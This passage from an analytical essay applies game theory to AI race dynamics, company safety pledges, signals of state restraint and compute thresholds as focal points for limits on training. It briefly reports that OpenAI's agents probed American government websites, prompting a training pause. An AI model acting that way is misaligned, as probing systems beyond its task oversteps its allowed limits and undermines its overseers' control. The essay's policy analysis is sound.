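If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, victory must be worth more than 102. If the enemy's forces are better protected and π is 0.1, it must be worth more than 910. The threat of retaliation thus makes waiting safe for both sides. In the AI race, a state that loses cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates it. If the winner instead loses control of its AI, the state that held back suffers too, so holding back offers little protection.

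This result does not refute MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to act before anyone has won, while sabotage is still possible. But it means that deterrence under MAIM depends on timing in a way that nuclear deterrence does not. Gan presents the shrinking response window in *Agreements Have a Clock* as a physical measure of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. However, the model counts only the resources used for monitoring and omits the secrets that inspectors might learn, which could be a government's main objection.

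### Promises by AI companies

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary pauses, but AI companies have promised some restraint without any threat of sabotage. A promise is a commitment in Schelling's sense only if others can see it and the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once had a published policy of pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

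The original pledge was visible, and breaking it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, but the company could rewrite the policy, so the pledge was binding only to the extent that rewriting it would be embarrassing. A promise to pause if competitors pause would give them a reason to slow down. Under the new policy's condition, a close competitor could bring about a pause only by first falling well behind.

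Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests how costly breaking such a promise would have to be. In the prisoner's dilemma calculated earlier from their payoff function, a firm gains about 1 by racing instead of pacing if its rival paces, and about 2 if its rival races. The unit is one year's initial profit. Suppose each firm has promised to pace and loses F if it races.

| Penalty for racing (F) | What the firms will do |
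|---|---|
| Below about 1 | Both race |
| Between about 1 and 2 | Both pace or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Above about 2 | Both pace |

A moderate penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the firms still have to trust each other. For a firm to keep its promise even when its rival is racing, the reputational damage from breaking it would have to equal about two years of the firm's initial profits. Anthropic's decision is consistent with a penalty that was too small, although the company could also have changed its mind about whether pausing alone would make anyone safer.

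In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (*Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, 2026).

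Altman's answer resembles tacit bargaining, because one company moved and its rival followed without a contract. But the companies matched each other on disclosure, and neither promised a particular speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disclosure makes pacing easier to sustain but does not rule out racing.

How much the evaluators constrain the companies will depend on the terms they work under. Secret racing would be risky for a company if its evaluators could speak to competitors and the public and it could not easily dismiss them. If they reported only to management, rivals would be as uncertain as before.

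The weeks after the exchange brought more costly actions, but few binding ones. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a new model, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The release broke no promise, because Amodei had proposed coordinating the pace with others, not slowing down alone. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, according to an Associated Press report that month. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

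On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The table compares these steps.

| Step | Can rivals see it? | What does it cost? | What binds the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pause pledge | Yes, in a published policy | Nothing until a pause is due, then lost time | Reputation only |
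| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, if the evaluators may report publicly | Some loss of secrecy | Reputation, and any terms protecting the evaluators |
| OpenAI's September pause | The announcement, but not easily the conduct | Delayed work on its best models | Nothing, since OpenAI decides when to resume |
| The accord with Trump | Yes | Auditing and new controls | Reputation, since the accord is voluntary |

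OpenAI's pause was probably the largest sacrifice of the four, but the company was responding to its own safety problems, so a competitor could not infer that OpenAI would hold back in a close race. The pause was an act of restraint but not a commitment, because OpenAI could end it as soon as circumstances changed.

### Reassuring a rival

Governments face a harder version of the companies' problem. If other states believe that the United States will soon gain overwhelming power through AI, they may attack before it does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could persuade them not to. In the paper, restraint means not using such power to threaten another nation's survival ("trampling"), rather than developing AI more slowly.

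This kind of restraint requires a pledge that adversaries believe. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, identified by other scholars, that might make such a pledge credible.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect sovereignty | Dominance may be worth more than reputation |
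| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may have to be enormous |

Sunk costs are a surprisingly weak signal of restraint, given that states often use them to show determination. A state that mobilises its army shows that it cares enough to bear the expense. But an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to appear restrained, since it hopes to dominate everyone later. It will therefore spend whatever a peaceful state would spend to avoid an early attack.

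In Patell and Guest's formal appendix, state A is about to gain overwhelming power, and state B must decide whether to attack first. Each side loses c in a war. If A later dominates B, an aggressive A gains V and B loses more than c. A can make a promise, and it loses m if it breaks it. If m is at least V, even an aggressive A keeps the promise and B has no reason to attack. If m is smaller, an aggressive A makes the promise and later breaks it, so B learns nothing from the promise.

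Suppose B would lose 10 in a war and 100 if A dominated it. If the promise is too weak to restrain an aggressive A, B attacks when it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10 per cent. Real governments are unsure about several things that affect this chance. If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a country the power to dominate, a 60 per cent chance that A will get that power first and a 40 per cent chance that A would then use it, the overall chance is 12 per cent and B attacks. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 9 per cent and B waits.

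This fits Patell and Guest's argument that partial reassurance could be enough when rivals are uncertain. However, a promise that every aggressive government would make cannot by itself lower B's estimate. The promise could lower it if aggressive governments differed in how much they wanted dominance, because a penalty of 40 would restrain those that would gain less than 40.

Patell and Guest discuss two reasons why promises about advanced AI are especially hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today could become trivial for a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The people in charge, or their aims, could also change before the promise matters. Anthropic's revision of its policy shows a similar problem on a smaller scale, since competitors had no assurance that the company's judgement in 2026 would match its earlier judgement.

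For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures. The United States could instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, give Congress more control over covert action and first strikes, and limit the secrecy of weapons programmes that use AI. Some of these could backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are close.

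Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas come closer to a paradox of Schelling's that they mention in a note: a state may have to limit its own freedom to limit an adversary's. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that disable its own data centres if it strikes first. Each measure needs a reliable test of who attacked whom, and both sides would have a reason to manipulate its result. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

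Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified five-year pause by the United States and China, aims to stop either country from gaining overwhelming power, whereas Patell and Guest ask what a country could promise about using it. A pause is easier to enforce than such a promise in one respect, because while neither country is far ahead, each can punish a violation by resuming its own work. Once a country is dominant, there may be nobody left who can punish it.

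The two proposals still depend on some of the same conditions. In both, a rival needs evidence about the AI systems it knows of, and confidence that there are no others in secret data centres. Chips held abroad could also support a pause, because the host country could shut them down if their owner resumed forbidden training. A pause has to end, and if one country then moved ahead, its rival would again want the assurances that Patell and Guest describe, perhaps only until it caught up.

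Roussel and colleagues gave conditions under which two states would each prefer a pause, but their model takes the states' fear of catastrophe as given and does not address the separate fear that a rival will use its AI to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks that states could deliberately build trust, though their own model shows how much states might have to give up for complete trust.

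### One history, several recommendations

Writers who draw on the same Cold War history have reached opposite conclusions about whether data centres should be left vulnerable. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that states should preserve the mutual vulnerability of their AI projects, because a project threatens rivals less if they can still disrupt it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also written for RAND, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

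Wildeford and Delaney describe another possibility, in which the United States protects its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

The nuclear record can plausibly be read in more than one way. American and Soviet cities were vulnerable, while each country protected its missiles and submarines so that it could retaliate. An analyst who compares a data centre to a city will want to leave it exposed, and one who compares it to a submarine will want to protect it. The analogy gives no basis for choosing between these comparisons, because a data centre can be both a valuable target and the source of a future weapon.

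In the earlier calculation, protecting data centres reduces s, the chance that sabotage works. When s falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the rival no longer has a reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller would count this as a gain in stability, while a supporter of MAIM would worry that nothing now stops the leading state from racing. To choose between these views, a government would have to compare the danger of an attack with the danger of an unrestrained project, and it cannot estimate either from the historical cases.

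The essays seldom say how large these effects would be. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting that states would deter each other in this way or recommending it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later restated the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions, which lets a reader dispute each claim separately. But a reader can accept that sabotage might fail, or that a broken promise would hurt a government's reputation, without knowing whether the effect is big enough to change anyone's decision. In the examples above, changing one probability by 10 or 20 percentage points was enough to make an attack worthwhile or pointless, and nobody has measured those probabilities for any actual government.

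## Can a compute threshold serve as a focal point?

Two states that wanted a ceiling on training runs could adopt a number that lawmakers have already written into law. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶, ten times as many, and California and New York have since adopted the same figure. These thresholds determine which developers must report on their work. None of the rules forbids training a larger model, so rivals who treated a threshold as a ceiling would be using it in a new way.

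### The numbers already in law

| Rule | Line | Status in October 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
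| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable models, but the developer may try to show that it doesn't. The EU's AI Office can enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An amendment that took effect days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

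California and New York both add a second tier, in which developers above 10²⁶ with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Wiley confirms in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's two thresholds match California's.

Officials set both thresholds by looking at the largest models of the day. Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the European threshold (10²⁵) was meant to catch models at the frontier, and the American one (10²⁶) only future models beyond it. By July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10²⁵, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶. The Commission's stated reason for its threshold, quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of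 Thresholds* (2024), was that the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood". That is a reason to examine such models, but it does not imply that danger begins at 10²⁵.

Later American lawmakers copied the number, apparently along with its wording. The executive order covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis shows the same phrase in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The phrase appears again in SB 53. SB 1047 also required a training cost above $100 million. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had both the compute and cost tests, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version conforms to California's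 later definition.

### Would rivals converge on one of them?

Whole powers of ten have a good chance of becoming focal points because there are so few of them. If negotiators could choose any figure with two significant digits from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, they would have 181 candidates, only three of which are whole powers of ten. Two of those three, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, are more likely choices because earlier rules have used them as thresholds.

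The 10²⁶ figure has also lasted. President Trump revoked the executive order on taking office, yet California adopted its number eight months later and New York followed in 2026. However, the two states had little reason to want different numbers, and a shared definition saves companies work, so this was close to a pure coordination game, the kind in which focal points work best in experiments. The precedents are also all Western. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that would use training compute as one criterion for "critical AI", but they report no Chinese number that could reinforce either existing one.

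Rivals could check a compute limit more easily than most other limits. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and the data centre's owner can confirm the amount without learning how the model works. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore occupy about 10,000 such chips for a year, and a run of 10²⁵ about 1,000. Newer chips are faster, so both runs would need fewer today, but the larger run would still need ten times as many chips as the smaller one, which would make it harder to hide.

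The main weakness is that models don't change abruptly at either number. A nuclear explosion differs from a conventional one in kind, whereas a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations is practically the same as one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶. If a rival reached 1.2 × 10²⁶, a government would have to decide whether to abandon the whole agreement over an excess that made no visible difference. If the government did nothing, it would have less reason to object to 1.5 × 10²⁶.

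Researchers have found some breaks along the scale, but in other places. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe how early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers only as right or wrong. Even if the jumps are real, other skills appeared at other amounts of compute, so the jumps do not single out one amount as the place to stop.

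A further difficulty is that there are two official numbers. Each side can cite a respectable precedent for the line it prefers, and the lines are not far apart in practice. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in 20 months. The two governments would probably want different lines. Suppose the leader's largest run so far is 3 × 10²⁶ and the follower's is 3 × 10²⁵. A ceiling of 10²⁶ lets the follower more than triple its largest run while the leader has to cut back, and a ceiling of 10²⁷ lets both continue. In the experiments with unequal payoffs, labels did little to help players coordinate when they preferred different outcomes in this way.

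Something similar has happened among allies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. That dispute was about paperwork, and states would have much more at stake in a dispute over a ceiling on their most powerful technology.

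The number is also easy to misunderstand. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the US threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, but the order counted total operations over the whole of training. A German trade article, *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, says this confusion is surprisingly common, even in official documents.

People who use the right unit can still disagree about what to count. Developers usually pre-train a model on a large body of data, then improve it with further training on selected tasks. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the later stages were small at the time, usually around 1 per cent of pre-training and at most about 14 per cent. The EU counts both, and so does California, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A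 model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 14 per cent more afterwards is below 10²⁶ if only pre-training counts, but above it if both do. Two governments that agreed on a limit of 10²⁶ could therefore still accuse each other of exceeding it.

### The free variable

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a compute limit fails as a focal point. A policy that has to spread among many people must survive retelling, and "you get about five words" that everybody can hold in common. People who hear a garbled version of "Shut it all down" can work out the original. With a compute limit, anyone can ask why the exponent isn't one higher or lower, and companies and governments will push for the value that suits them. The essay allows for an exception if some number becomes a "Schelling number". Among American state legislators, 10²⁶ has partly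 become one.

The essay describes a full halt as a pause on all research involving smarter-than-human systems, so governments would still have to decide which systems those are. Its preferred alternative, a single organisation with the sole right to do advanced AI research, has the same problem. The essay predicts that governments would enforce that monopoly by banning everyone else from training past "a certain compute threshold". Zero is more conspicuous than 10²⁶, but banning a particular kind of training still requires defining it, and compute is the easiest criterion to measure.

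The opposite argument is that size is the natural place to draw the line. An outsider with no access to a model can still ask how big it is, much as anyone can ask whether a weapon is nuclear. The systems behind the most striking advances have all been large, and dangerous systems may be impossible to build below some scale. Large systems are also expensive, which limits the number of parties that must agree.

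This is a good reason to limit size, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. Unlike the question about nuclear weapons, which has a yes-or-no answer, "How big is it?" has a range of answers, so the threshold's exponent still has to be chosen. The two arguments are therefore compatible. Compute is a conspicuous dimension on which to draw a line, but whether a particular point on it becomes conspicuous depends on history and habit.

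### Two different jobs

Most of the published debate is about using compute thresholds as a filter, an easy way for a regulator to decide which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler defend them for this purpose only. They recommend that crossing the threshold trigger notification and testing, and that the test results then determine what precautions the developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues take nearly the same view, and want the law to include a way to update the threshold.

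Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024, and Cohere's primer summarises it. Better data, later training and new designs can all improve a model without much more compute, and the risk depends on how people use it. The primer's examples include Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which outperforms the older BLOOM with 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large one trained on little. Cohere also has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. But its main point is hard to deny, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk.

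Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the critics' alternative would be worse for small companies. Without an initial filter, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests of dangerous capabilities, including thousands of tests on models that could not plausibly have any. This argument is persuasive when the threshold is used as a filter, because mistakes are then fairly minor. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models undergo unnecessary tests, and if it is too high, the regulator can lower it.

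A compute ceiling between rival governments depends on what each expects the other to do, so a conspicuous number is more valuable for a ceiling than for a filter. A filter works even if nobody finds its number memorable, because a court can fine a company that ignores the filter. A mistaken number also does more harm in a ceiling, because an unnecessary ceiling could delay a country's progress by years, whereas an unnecessary test takes weeks.

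Hooker's objection also has more force against a ceiling than against a filter, where a company that trains a smaller, cleverer model only escapes some reporting. Under a ceiling, a state can use the same method to gain capability while visibly keeping its word, which leaves its rival with no violation to punish.

### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log *a* years. Pistillo and colleagues cite research on image and language models in which algorithmic progress had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. The table compares that rate with two faster ones.

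| Algorithmic progress per year | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The American threshold was set three years ago this month, in October 2023. At any of these rates, a developer could now reach the capability that required 10²⁶ operations then while staying below the lower European threshold. The rates are averages, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

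Meanwhile the largest training runs have been growing. If their compute grew fourfold a year, a threshold kept just above the frontier would have had to rise 64-fold in three years, from 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁷. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, a threshold that tracked a fixed capability would have had to fall 27-fold over the same period. The two thresholds would now differ by a factor of more than 1,700, although they began at the same number. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should fall if smaller models become dangerous and rise if experience shows that models above it are safe. Transformer's article leaves open which way the threshold should move.

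Further training makes pre-training compute an even less precise guide to a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in pre-training compute. A model pre-trained with 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform like one pre-trained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the American threshold of 10²⁶.

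Developers have also shifted compute from training to inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gave better answers by reasoning at length first, and Transformer acknowledges that such models weaken the link between training compute and capability. Pistillo and colleagues note that one request uses far less compute than a training run, but that all the requests to a popular model can together exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A ceiling on training would not limit how long a model reasons or how many copies run at once, so a state could comply with it and still use its spare chips to run a million copies of a permitted model.

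OpenAI's own releases gave the clearest evidence that such a threshold can fail. Transformer's article had proposed setting one between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5, on the view that frontier models arrive in waves with gaps between them. Such a gap would have been the closest thing to a visible break in the scale. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5. This one reversal does not end the long trend towards larger training runs, but it shows that a threshold meant to separate two generations of models can cover the older one and miss the newer.

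### What a race model could contribute

The rising safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a level of capability, so negotiators would have to convert it into operations before they could use it as a ceiling. A simple conversion treats capability as depending on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that firms that race increase their compute fourfold a year while algorithms improve by a factor of a, and that safety advances at a fraction g of racing speed. Effective compute may then grow by (4a)^g a year. Algorithms supply a factor of a without any extra operations, so the ceiling on operations should change each year by a factor of

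(4a)^g / a

If a is 3 and g is 0.5, this is √12 / 3, or about 1.15, so the ceiling rises by 15 per cent a year. The next table shows where a ceiling that starts at 10²⁶ should be three years later.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.8 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ |

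The values of g are invented, and a ceiling might slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less compute for experiments. But the formula shows why informed people can disagree about whether the ceiling should rise or fall. If safety requires moving at half of racing speed, the ceiling should fall when algorithms improve faster than compute would otherwise grow, and rise when they improve more slowly. If algorithms improve exactly fourfold a year, it should stay where it is.

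A race model can also show how much firms lose when the line is set too high or too low. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a hazard of 0.08, each firm's prospects are worth 6.7 if both pace and 5.6 if both race. One unit of capability in that example is a year of racing, or a 12-fold increase in effective compute if a is 3, which is close to the difference between the European and American lines. Suppose the firms start at the true safety threshold but agree on a line one unit too low. They must pause for two years before they can advance along it, and their prospects are worth 6.1. If they agree on a line one unit too high, they race up to it and then advance slowly while bearing the full hazard, and their prospects are worth only 4.7.

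So these firms lose a little if the line is too low, but they end up worse off than in an open race if it is too high. This favours the lower of two uncertain numbers. The result depends on the example's assumption that the full hazard appears as soon as firms pass the threshold. If the hazard grew gradually, a small overshoot would do less harm.

Analysts can even use the model to check whether a focal number would matter. In this example it would matter only at hazards between 0.05 and 0.10, where racing and pacing are both equilibria.

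The model cannot supply its own starting point, which is the number of operations current safety methods can handle. Negotiators who disagree about that number will also disagree about the ceiling, however good their equations are.

### A line that moves

In the race model, the threshold usually has to change over time, but a focal point is easiest to maintain when it is fixed. Each revision lets both sides bargain again for a number that suits them. It also weakens the precedent, since a rival that has seen the threshold move from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ has less reason to expect it to stay there. Cohere recommends dynamic thresholds instead of static ones, which is sensible for a filter that one regulator controls. Two rivals would first need to agree on who may change the number and on what evidence, and there is no public measure of safety progress that both could use.

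Existing laws differ in how their thresholds can be revised. The European Commission can change its compute threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass the threshold. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. A threshold that only a new statute can change is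 awkward for a regulator but easier for everyone else to rely on.

Rivals could try to make the focal point a rule for moving the threshold instead of the number itself. "Divide by ten every two years" is short, needs no new negotiation and keeps the threshold on whole powers of ten. It lowers the threshold about 3.2-fold a year, which suits a threshold meant to track a fixed capability if algorithms improve threefold a year. After four years the threshold would have fallen 100-fold, compared with the 81-fold fall that algorithmic progress required. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the required fall would be almost 1,300-fold and the threshold would be 13 times too high. The rule relies on a single forecast of algorithmic progress, and the parties would have to accept the forecast's errors or renegotiate.

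A more direct solution is to base the threshold on what a model can do. A rule against AI that can help an amateur build a biological weapon has an obvious purpose, and algorithmic progress does not make it obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests track risk better than compute does, but the tests are harder to carry out and happen later. A developer can add up the operations for a planned run, but a model has to exist before anyone can test it, so by the time a test shows that a rival has crossed the threshold, the rival already has the model.

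Rivals would also have to agree on the test. Under SB 53, large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which works for a disclosure law but would do little to reassure a suspicious government. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The Act itself defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That definition rises with the frontier, so it would be useless as a ceiling.

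The filter that Heim and Koessler recommend suggests a compromise. Rivals could agree that any training run above a fixed number of operations requires joint inspection and testing, and base the decision about the model on the results. The threshold could then stay fixed for a time, though not indefinitely, while the tests changed, and a small error in placing it would matter less than under an outright ban. Starting at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ would add 2.1 years before dangerous models could be trained below the threshold if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 1.3 years if they improve sixfold. But inspectors would have to find and monitor training runs a tenth of the size.
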